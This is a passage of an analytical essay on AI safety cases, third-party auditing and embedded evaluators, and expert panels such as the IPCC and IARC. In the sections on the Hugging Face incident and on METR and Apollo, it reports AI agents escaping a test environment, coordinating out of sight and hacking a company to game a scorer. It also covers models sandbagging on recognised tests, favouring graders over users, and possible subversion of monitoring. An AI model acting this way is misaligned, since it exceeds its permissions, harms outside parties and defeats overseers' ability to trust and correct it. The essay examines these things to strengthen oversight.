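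The main *claim* of a safety case is what the developer wants others to accept. The developer breaks it into sub-claims that someone can check and supports each one with *evidence*, such as test results or design records. The *argument* is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the sub-claims and the sub-claims to the main claim. A *defeater* is a reason to doubt one of these steps, for example that the evidence is wrong, or that it is right but doesn't prove the point. The developer has to answer each defeater or admit that it remains open.

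Take an invented example, in which a developer claims that its model cannot break into a well-defended company network on its own. Its case has three sub-claims:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Defeater | A possible answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any such break-in requires the attacker to move from one machine to others without detection | Records of past attacks, and the opinion of security experts | The model might trick an employee into handing over an administrator's password, and so skip this step | Outside experts search for other routes, and the developer tests the model on each |
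| The model fails at this step on realistic practice networks | No success in 200 attempts | A software fault might make the practice networks impossible for anyone to get through | Human professionals complete the same exercise |
| The tests drew out the best that the model can do | Testers gave it good tools, plenty of time and extra training | The model might have recognised the tests and held back | Testers reward the model for success and check whether its score suddenly jumps |

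The argument is that the model can't break in if a break-in requires the step, the model fails at the step, and nobody could have got better performance out of it. All three sub-claims have to be true, so doubts about each add up. A reviewer who is 90% sure of each would be about 73% sure of the conclusion if the possible errors were independent, and might be only 70% sure if they weren't. The case also applies only to the stated setting. If the developer later connects the model to new tools, the third sub-claim may no longer hold, and someone has to redo the work.

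Real safety cases are much longer. Anthropic published sketches of AI safety cases in 2024 and expected that a full one could easily run to hundreds of pages.

### Where AI safety cases depart from engineering practice

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety and law at the University of York, think that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without enough of the method. They point out that AI researchers usually justify safety cases by citing the method's record in other industries. That record doesn't support using safety cases for AI if the AI version leaves out the techniques behind it.

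Their main complaint is about timing. In aviation or nuclear power, engineers begin the safety case early in development and maintain it until they retire the system. Most AI safety cases concern the decision to release a finished model. In effect, developers argue that the model is safe because testers found nothing badly wrong with it. An aircraft maker does run tests, for instance on what a bird strike does to a propeller, but its case rests mostly on design decisions that made accidents less likely. Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to record similar choices, such as which dangerous material they removed from the training data. The invented case about network break-ins has the weakness they describe, because it depends entirely on tests of a finished model.

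They also find gaps in the arguments themselves. A template by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute cites evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, but gives no argument connecting the evidence to the claim. They also ask when a flaw becomes a hazard. Some AI researchers consider only catastrophes, which they define by thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. A safety engineer would want to know about a model that pursues the wrong goal long before the damage reached that level.

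In the engineering procedure they recommend, a developer first lists the hazards and eliminates those it can. It then reduces the likelihood or severity of the others, and someone with the authority to accept the remaining risk does so and records why. They sketch such a case for two hazards, a model that deceives its developers and a model that helps with weapons of mass destruction. The sketch covers development, release and use after release, but it is an outline that draws on other people's research, so it doesn't establish that any developer could complete a convincing version. They acknowledge that AI has no settled standards from which to derive detailed safety requirements, and that many of the quantitative methods engineers use elsewhere may not work for AI.

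### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

OpenAI has since applied the argument to an earlier stage, training. In July 2026 its AI agents hacked the platform Hugging Face. The following month, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) until it had more evidence that its models would behave as intended. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier run of this kind continues. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, though OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and doubts that AI can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

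The technical part of the case would cover how the developer trains the model to behave, confines it, and monitors what it does. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists some of the measures. Developers would track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and block further progress if the rate reached preset levels. They would store records of AI agents' actions where nobody could alter them. If an urgent alert went unanswered, the training run would pause automatically.

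The review procedure is the more interesting part for the burden of proof. As 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, reported for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, it would work like this:

1. The team that wants to train the model writes the safety case.
2. Another member of staff writes a dissent, which looks for holes in the case and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
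3. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.
4. Auditors get enough access to check whether the case is valid.
5. If someone discovers a problem that might invalidate the case, such as a new security hole, the company carries out a plan to pause every affected run.

This answers part of the York group's criticism because the argument begins before the model is finished. But the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, and Feakins and colleagues had warned against writing a separate case for each stage, because decisions at one stage affect the risks at the next. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it has introduced safety cases and now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release.

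In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought the full list of measures would put OpenAI "miles ahead" of existing practice if the company carried it out. He would also give a veto to the board and to technical staff. Even then, he doubted that the measures would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI, partly because, like Weinberg, he distrusts lists of risks presented as complete.

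OpenAI would also be judging its own case, because the senior leaders who hold the vetoes work for the company that wants the model. The training team has to persuade its own superiors, and the public has to trust those superiors.

### The Nimrod Review and confirmation bias

A safety case can fail badly even in an industry with decades of practice. In September 2006 a Nimrod, a British reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared the fleet's safety case for the Ministry of Defence. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in the *Nimrod Review* (2009) that a careful safety case would have found the danger and prevented the accident. Instead, the people involved assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and they treated the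 safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified".

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks the method itself encourages this. In a 2011 paper on safety cases in certification, she argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe will notice the evidence that agrees with them and overlook the rest, which is known as confirmation bias. She wants engineers to assume that the system is unsafe and look for ways it could cause an accident. She also complained that hardly anyone had tested whether safety cases make systems safer than other forms of regulation do. An AI developer with a release date and competitors seems at least as prone to the bias as an aircraft maker. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose criticism Feakins and colleagues discuss, also expects safety cases to harm people's thinking, and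 would rather developers concentrated on gathering evidence.

Defenders reply that the Nimrod case was a bad safety case. Feakins and colleagues call the result "paper safety" and think a developer can avoid it by starting with the hazards and writing the argument as the work goes on. This would partly answer Leveson's objection, because looking for hazards means looking for ways the system is unsafe, but the developer would still want to reach a particular answer.

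Defenders propose independent challenge, in which someone who gains nothing from the release tries to break the argument. The dissent in OpenAI's procedure is a weak form of this, since a colleague writes it. A stronger form began in November 2026. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI let a team from Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, examine claims about whether its models secretly work against the company. Apollo will ask, for instance, whether training rewarded such behaviour and whether OpenAI's monitoring would reveal it. The answers would be close to the sub-claims of a safety case, and an outside organisation is looking for reasons to doubt them.

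The ministry also appointed the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser on the Nimrod safety case, but Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ had signed off the work without checking it properly. Independent reviewers need enough time and expertise to find mistakes, and they need to face consequences for missing them.

### Whether the burden amounts to a ban

Critics also object on economic grounds that a burden of proof no developer can meet amounts to a ban. If Weinberg was right about the limits of experiments, no developer can prove that its model is completely harmless. The public would lose whatever good the model might have done, and would hardly notice, because nobody can identify the patients an unreleased model would have helped. The economist Sam Peltzman made a similar argument about medicine in 1973, estimating that the 1962 amendments had cut the flow of new drugs by more than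 half and had harmed patients more than they helped. The decline had begun before Congress acted, however. Even a burden that developers can meet would favour the largest of them, since a start-up can't easily write hundreds of pages of argument for each model.

Supporters of this burden of proof argue that no sensible version of it demands proof of zero risk. The FDA doesn't require that for drugs. British safety law requires operators to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", so they may stop when the cost of a further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Anthropic similarly wrote in 2024 that a mathematical guarantee of safety was probably infeasible, but that a safety case should still be clear and checkable, ideally with an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe.

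This works well for ordinary hazards but less well for the most extreme ones. Engineers measure risk by combining a harm's probability with its severity. Feakins and colleagues observe that if a model had even a negligible chance of ending human civilisation, the severity would appear to be infinite. They suggest "as low as reasonably practicable" as a solution, but it's hard to see how any precaution could be disproportionate to an infinite loss. To avoid banning everything, somebody has to decide what probability of catastrophe is low enough to accept.

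OpenAI's own requirements haven't acted as a ban on releases. OpenAI says the requirements slow its releases, and it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, but it later released GPT-6.2 Astra. This is weak evidence about how a legal burden of proof would work, because OpenAI chose the standard and could relax it.

Some supporters accept that the burden of proof would sometimes amount to a ban. They think a developer that can't make a reasonable case that its system is safe shouldn't be allowed to proceed. David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI until the autumn of 2026, argues in an essay quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* that AI companies work with far less rigour than nuclear engineers, even though an irreversible loss of control would do much more harm than any single meltdown. OpenAI accepts a ban of this kind for one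 technology, fully autonomous self-improvement, in which AI systems would develop their successors without people. According to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, the company says that nobody should pursue it "unless and until it can be done safely".

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have since proposed a more general rule that would require companies to prove they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to cross an agreed level of capability, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They left open how anyone would enforce the rule and what part governments would play, so for now a developer that fails to prove its case can release the model anyway.

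## The case for outside evaluators with access to company systems

A developer can't publish much of the evidence in its safety case. Some people conclude that qualified outsiders should examine this evidence on everyone else's behalf and publish their conclusions, with as much of their reasoning as they can disclose. Readers would still have to take the rest on trust, but they would be trusting people who didn't build the model.

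Anthropic accepts this argument. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the company's evidence could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, including details of its computing power and training. Anthropic wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does.

The case for outside evaluators applies even when developers are honest. A developer might claim, truthfully, that training never rewarded its model for deceiving people. Nobody outside the company could check this without the training records, and the developer has good reason to keep those from competitors. Apollo Research suggests that a third party read the records and report only whether they support the claim.

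Apollo, which would get some of the work if companies used outside evaluators, argues that outsiders may find problems that a developer's own staff miss. It concedes that developers know their training runs better than any outsider could, but thinks that detecting *scheming* (a model secretly working against its developer) takes different skills from building models. Scheming research doesn't help a company stand out from its competitors, so an outside group can build up the expertise once and use it at several companies. Apollo adds that this only works if outside assessment becomes normal across the industry.

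The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading developers, supports a more limited role for outside evaluators. It thinks their assessments can complement a company's internal safety work but can't replace it, and are most useful for models near a danger threshold or for classified subjects on which the developer lacks data.

### What an AI audit would involve

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed plan. Its 48 authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stephen Casper and staff of several organisations that already test AI models, though not every author endorses every claim. The paper defines an audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both require deep, secure access to non-public information.

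An auditor has to check both whether a company's claims are accurate and whether its practices are sound. A company that truthfully reported weak safeguards would pass only the first check.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and wider social effects such as addiction to AI. They also want auditors to examine the whole company. They call it an *abstraction error* to draw conclusions about a company from tests of one model. For example, a company might protect its public model well while its staff use a more capable one with fewer controls.

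They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell a reader how much confidence an audit deserves:

| Level | How the auditors work | What a reader can conclude | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | They rely heavily on information from the company and look mainly at a particular system | The system has the properties described, provided that the company's information is right | The best existing practice, and the recommended minimum for frontier AI |
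| AAL-2 | They see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements, and consider risks across the company | Outsiders have checked some of the main claims about the company's risks, but other claims still depend on its word | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | They take still fewer assumptions for granted and examine a fuller range of systems, processes and risks | The findings apply to the company broadly and depend much less on its word, but it could still have deceived the auditors | Not yet feasible |
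| AAL-4 | They have enough access and evidence to detect serious deception | The company hasn't misled the auditors about anything important | Not yet feasible |

The levels describe the audit rather than the company's safety, so a company could receive a terrible report at AAL-4. More worryingly, a company that set out to deceive its auditors might succeed at either of the levels that are currently achievable.

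An audit can also go out of date within days if the company changes its model or safeguards. Brundage and colleagues want each conclusion to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically when those assumptions stop being true. Auditors would examine what changes slowly, such as how a company makes safety decisions, at regular intervals. They would carry out extra reviews after a release or a serious incident, and software would monitor whatever changes fastest.

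The auditors would choose their own tests and measures instead of confirming that the company had run its tests correctly. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. Its board and executives, and sometimes regulators, would receive the full report, while the public might get a shorter or redacted one.

Brundage and colleagues compare this with financial auditing, in which accountants examine confidential records and publish an opinion that investors rely on. The comparison is more helpful on secrecy than on standards, because accountants can check a company's books against detailed rules, while AI has few agreed rules about what adequate safety looks like. The plan includes measures to build up the profession, such as accreditation and an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the body that Congress created to oversee accounting firms after the Enron scandal. Until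 those exist, two competent AI auditors could examine the same company and reach different verdicts without either making a mistake.

### Why testing the final model isn't enough

Outside evaluators have traditionally tested a finished model shortly before its release. Some have had less than a week, others more than 20 working days, and many models have had no outside testing before release. Apollo thinks even the longer testing periods start too late.

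One reason to give outside evaluators access is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested. Apollo Research (2026) argued in May that evaluators need deeper access, including to the model's internal workings, because more tests of the same kind would not solve this problem.

Access to earlier versions of the model would help too. If a bad behaviour appeared halfway through training and then disappeared, the developer may have fixed it, or the model may have learned to hide it. Someone who sees only the finished model can't investigate which happened, or even know that the behaviour ever appeared. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites the group's joint research with OpenAI, which found that as reinforcement learning progresses, models can increasingly favour what a grader prefers over what users have asked for. The researchers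 needed models from several stages of training to see that trend.

The other reason is that companies use their models before they release them. Staff may give an unreleased model access to the company's code and let it run long tasks. A test just before release comes too late to prevent any harm from that use.

Brundage and colleagues agree that audits should cover internal use. Apollo's argument seems strong on this point, but it shows only that evaluators need to look earlier, not that they would understand what they found.

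### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has tried a broader kind of assessment. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally between 16 February and 16 March. METR examined whether these agents could start a *rogue deployment*, which it defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

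The procedure went as follows:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chain of thought (the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers).
2. Each company also supplied confidential information about what those models could do, how its staff used and monitored AI, and how fast its AI was improving.
3. METR ran its own tests on these models and on public ones. It also drew on published research and on a separate exercise at Anthropic, in which an embedded tester tried to find flaws in the company's safeguards.
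4. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its confidential information METR could disclose.
5. METR wrote the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it.

METR organised its findings under means, motive and opportunity. Means are the harmful things an agent is able to do, motive is whether it might try them, and opportunity is whether it could succeed against the company's safeguards. A rogue deployment requires all three. A capable agent won't start one if it never attempts anything harmful, or if monitoring software stops its attempts at once.

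METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. The agents lacked the means to make these deployments highly robust, so a company that took serious measures against one could probably have ended it. METR expected this to change substantially within months and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

This was an advance on testing one model before one release, because METR looked at four competitors at the same time and considered their safeguards as well as their models. However, "plausibly" means only that METR couldn't rule out a small rogue deployment, and a reader can't turn that into a probability. The companies also took part voluntarily, and METR allowed any of them to withdraw without the public finding out.

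### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, outsiders had to examine a real incident. While OpenAI was testing its AI agents' hacking skills, a group of them left the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts many of the world's downloadable AI models. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents had probably done it.

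Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another non-profit, investigated. OpenAI first gave them two days on site and later invited them back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.)

The investigators published their findings on 26 August. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. They thought the attack was mainly an attempt to discover how the test's scoring software worked, rather than to steal the answers.

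Three people couldn't read all of this, since at one minute per item it would have taken each of them about 49 eight-hour days. They acknowledged relying heavily on AI agents for the analysis, and that these have "significantly worse judgment and reliability" than human researchers. Greenblatt wrote afterwards that the agents' work often left out key details, or was wrong or overconfident. He also said he lacked good methods for understanding what many AI agents are doing when they work together.

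The message counts are therefore more reliable than the explanations of why hundreds of agents did something. Software can count messages accurately, but explaining the agents' behavior requires interpreting their written reasoning, which is the task the investigators' AI assistants did worst.

The July incident also bears on METR's conclusion from the spring. The agents began in an authorised test, so this was not a clear case of a rogue deployment. But several hundred of them did something nobody had permitted, and OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to establish that the agents were responsible. METR's warning looks reasonable in hindsight, although a single incident can't show how good its method is, and its spring report did not lead anyone to prevent the attack.

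### Anthropic's agreement with METR

On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, committed his company to bringing in *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside a developer and use its internal systems. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

The negotiations were difficult. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both companies wanted considerable control over what evaluators could publish because they feared for their trade secrets. On 14 October METR publicly asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about any redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day.

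Under that agreement, six METR employees have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the details of how Anthropic's models are built. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and company practices. It can insist on narrow redactions, but METR may publicly disagree with them. Anthropic is also encouraging its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

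METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic has designed three tiers:

- Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, though Anthropic may still redact information and the evaluators may object publicly.
- The highest tier adds employee-like access, with similar rights to publish.

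SecureBio, which is in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. If its review is favourable, the public cannot know whether Anthropic would have let it publish an unfavourable one. A reader who hears that "independent evaluators" have examined an Anthropic claim should therefore check which tier they were in.

### OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators

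On 16 November, OpenAI named Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

Apollo has the most ambitious task. A team of six will spend four months inside OpenAI looking for *subversion*, which means attempts by a model to undermine the mechanisms that keep it, or its successors, aligned and under control. It will test four claims, as thezvi quotes them from the announcement:

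1. Training did not give the models an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong evaluations, including determined attempts to provoke subversion, do not produce it.
3. The models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. If a model did reason its way to subversion, the reasoning would be detectable.

The fourth claim matters most, because the second and third depend on it. If OpenAI's monitoring couldn't have detected subversion, a clean record from tests and internal use would prove very little. Apollo will publish one report on training and another on evaluations, internal use and detectability.

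METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, especially any that the company's own tests missed. It can set its own priorities within that run. METR and OpenAI are also discussing an assessment of whether OpenAI's monitoring software would detect such behaviour.

Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will examine whether OpenAI's tests of its models' alignment are good enough. Its staff have six weeks from early December and plan a broader assessment in 2027. Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, the study of how models work internally, will monitor and debug training runs, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work, thezvi thinks.

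The terms are tighter than those METR has at Anthropic. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) describes Apollo's, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out that group's own:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What evaluators can see | Roughly what the company's risk assessment teams can see | Code, training data, records and earlier model versions, for models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety case documents |
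| What the company can withhold | Customer data, legally privileged documents and model architecture | Anything that raises security, intellectual property or technical problems | Anything extra that Transluce asks for |
| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | With staff approved by OpenAI | With researchers approved by OpenAI |
| Publication | No veto, and METR can dispute redactions publicly | OpenAI may ask for redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may ask for redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on models that only OpenAI uses |

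Apollo also can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer told Apollo that managers had ignored a warning about a training run. If OpenAI declined to confirm this and Apollo couldn't find the warning in the records, Apollo could tell the public that OpenAI had refused to confirm something and that this limited Apollo's conclusions, but it couldn't repeat what the engineer had said. The rule protects OpenAI from false rumours, but it also makes it hard to report anything that nobody wrote down.

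Transluce can't publish what it learns about unreleased models. This is a bigger problem for the public, because the case for embedding evaluators is largely that dangers can arise before a release. The full report will still go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone with authority over the company will see it.

Both groups won the right to describe the limits of their evaluations. Transluce will report what access it requested and what OpenAI refused. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions and which questions it couldn't answer. Readers can then at least judge how much to trust the findings, which they usually can't do for the tests in a system card.

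### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September, but many AI safety researchers think OpenAI's terms fall well short of that promise. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objected in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem to have permission to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Ordinary employees can do both. She thinks interviews matter because staff can tell evaluators what the evaluators have overlooked. If an employee who isn't on Apollo's approved list approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, so an employee who wanted to report a problem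 privately would probably stay silent.

Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for outsiders investigating the Hugging Face attack, called the September promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company was now quietly abandoning. He was one of three safety employees OpenAI had recently fired. He has reason to be critical, but he knows better than most what the investigators needed.

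OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. A spokesperson added that assessors can ask to speak to employees outside the approved list, and that they have a process for getting company statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, wrote that the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's list, which includes source code, training data and monitoring systems.

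This answers the charge that the programme is empty, because very few outsiders have ever seen such things at OpenAI, but not the charge that Altman promised something else. The lack of standards isn't a very good excuse, since Anthropic had reached a more generous agreement with one of the same evaluators a month earlier.

OpenAI's approach still has advantages. An evaluator with a precise claim to test knows what evidence to ask for, and readers can tell whether it answered the question. METR's staff at Anthropic can investigate anything that seems suspicious, but they may examine each issue less thoroughly. Narrow questions work well for dangers that somebody has already thought of, but broad access is better for finding others, such as the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI had not expected.

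### What companies have agreed to, and what the law requires

OpenAI presents its programme as part of its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed with President Trump at the end of September. The companies pledged to monitor what their AI systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions and values. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that they also promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices.

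The Accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Its promise is also loose enough to cover very different arrangements. thezvi thinks OpenAI's agreements plausibly satisfy the Accord even though they don't satisfy Altman's pledge.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to disclose how far they involved outside evaluators in assessing a new model, but it doesn't require them to involve any. Two California bills introduced in 2025 would have given evaluators a more formal position:

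- SB 813, as introduced, would have let the state's attorney general authorise private bodies to certify AI models. Certification was to be voluntary, but a certified developer would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over injuries and property damage.
- AB 1405 dealt with the auditors. They would have had to register with the state, and members of the public could have reported them for misconduct.

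SB 813 would have given developers a reason to accept outside scrutiny, and AB 1405 would have partly protected the public from bad auditors. In their early forms, neither bill would have forced an unwilling developer to give outside evaluators access to its systems.

### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares its arrangement with banking, where regulators station examiners permanently inside the largest banks. These examiners also work on site, read confidential records, and get to know an institution over years instead of inspecting it once.

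But bank examiners have legal powers. In the United States, federal law allows the examiners of national banks to look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Obstructing them is a crime. Their agencies can fine a bank, remove its executives, and order it to stop an unsafe practice. METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. It can report alarming findings to Anthropic and, within agreed limits, to the public, but it can't make the company do anything. A bank's choice of charter partly determines which agency examines it, but the bank has to admit that agency's examiners, whereas AI companies pick their evaluators and negotiate what they may see.

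The teams also differ in size, as Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, who draw on decades of established procedure. Six people with employee-level access have as many documents to deal with as employees do, and Krell expects them to spend most of their time just keeping up. He still prefers this arrangement to none.

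METR has one advantage over bank examiners, which is that it can publish its findings. Examiners' reports are confidential by law, so depositors never see them, whereas published evaluations can influence customers, legislators and rival companies. According to Boise State Public Radio, a recent outside report on how much Anthropic uses AI to speed up its own model development has raised concern about how close companies are to AI that builds its successors.

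Publicity may be a poor substitute for legal powers, but those powers don't guarantee much by themselves. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 outstanding warnings from its supervisors. The Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was and had done too little to make it fix the problems they did identify.

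## The case for large panels of independent scientists

An outside evaluator usually knows one company or one kind of danger very well. A government writing a law on AI and biological weapons has to consider much more, including the 2025 virus trial, SecureBio's tests, the developers' system cards, and the views of biologists who disagree about whether a novice could ever do the work. These sources support different conclusions, so anyone with an interest in the outcome can quote only the ones that favor their side.

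Some people want a large panel of scientists to weigh the evidence on frontier AI and report where they agree and disagree. One reason is that any single study or evaluator may have a blind spot, and dozens of people from different disciplines are less likely to share it. A panel whose members hold opposing views is also easier to trust. If a scientist who fears AI and one who thinks the fear is exaggerated both sign a statement, a minister can rely on it without deciding which of them is right in general. If they can't agree on the wording, the minister learns that neither side can fairly call the matter settled.

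How well a large panel works depends on who sits on it, what its members may read, and how they report disagreement. Other fields have made very different choices about all three.

### How the IPCC assesses climate science

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has 195 member governments, does no research of its own. It assesses what others have published, as follows:

1. Governments agree on the outline of a report.
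2. Governments and observer organisations nominate experts, and the IPCC's elected scientific leaders choose the authors. For the sixth assessment they chose 721 people from 2,858 nominees.
3. Outside experts review the first draft, and experts and governments review the second. Review editors check that the authors deal with every comment. The 2021 volume on physical science attracted 78,007 of them.
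4. The authors draft a short summary for policymakers. Government delegates approve it line by line and by consensus, while the authors make sure that each sentence still agrees with the full report.

A government that has approved every line of an IPCC summary can't easily dismiss it later. But any government can also delay a sentence it dislikes. In 2014 delegates removed several charts from the summary on cutting emissions because the charts grouped countries by income, though they stayed in the longer report.

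The IPCC also has a fixed language for uncertainty. Authors rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement about it as low, medium or high. From these two ratings they judge their *confidence* in the finding, on a five-step scale from very low to very high. When they can put a number on an outcome, they also give its *likelihood*:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
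| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Confidence and likelihood are different things. Someone can have very high confidence that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads.

A fixed scale lets readers see how a judgement changes. The IPCC judged it "likely" in 2001 that humans had caused most of the recent warming, "very likely" (over 90%) in 2007, and "extremely likely" (at least 95%) in 2013. But the psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues found in 2009 that people typically read "very likely" as well below 90%, and they recommended printing the numbers beside the words.

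A panel on AI could use the confidence scale now. It could write with high confidence that some models recognise some tests as tests, because both developers and outsiders have observed this. It would have low confidence in any statement about how much AI improves a novice's chances of making a virus, since the 2025 trial was inconclusive. It could rarely use the likelihood scale, because nobody has a robust way to estimate the probabilities.

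Panels can also do badly on the dangers that scientists understand least. In 2001 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by 9 to 88 centimetres by 2100. In 2007 the top of the range fell to 59 centimetres, largely because the IPCC left out future acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica, which it couldn't yet model. It said so, but a hurried reader could mistake 59 centimetres for the worst case. An AI panel that reported only what its members could agree to quantify would probably understate catastrophic risks in the same way.

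The IPCC is also very slow. It chose the authors of its sixth assessment in 2018 and finished the last part in 2023.

### How IARC classifies causes of cancer

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, uses smaller groups and gives them a narrower question. A working group of perhaps 20 scientists meets for about a week to decide whether something can cause cancer. Nobody with a conflict of interest, such as pay from a manufacturer, may join. IARC can invite specialists who have one, but only to answer questions, not to draft the evaluation or take part in the final decision.

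The group rates the evidence from humans, laboratory animals and studies of how the substance acts in the body, then combines the ratings according to set rules. For instance, sufficient evidence in humans puts a substance in Group 1, "carcinogenic to humans". The lower groups are "probably carcinogenic", "possibly carcinogenic" and "not classifiable".

These groups describe *hazard*, which is whether something can cause cancer, and not *risk*, which also depends on how much of it people encounter and how strong the effect is. Many newspapers missed the difference when IARC put processed meat in Group 1, alongside tobacco, in 2015. The evidence that each causes cancer is strong, but IARC cited estimates of about 34,000 cancer deaths a year from diets high in processed meat and about a million from smoking.

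AI companies' danger thresholds are closer to hazard classes than to measures of risk. When OpenAI rates a model "High" for biology, it is mostly describing what the model could do without safeguards, not how likely an attack is. A body like the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) could take over this classification from the companies. Under IARC's rule on specialists, it could question the companies' engineers without giving them a vote.

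IARC's rules on evidence would be harder to copy. Its working groups consider only publicly available material. This partly explains why IARC and the European Food Safety Authority disagreed about the weedkiller glyphosate. IARC called it "probably carcinogenic" in 2015. A few months later the European authority, which also used unpublished studies from manufacturers, concluded that it was unlikely to cause cancer. An AI panel with IARC's rule would have to ignore most of what developers know about their models.

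### Votes on new drugs

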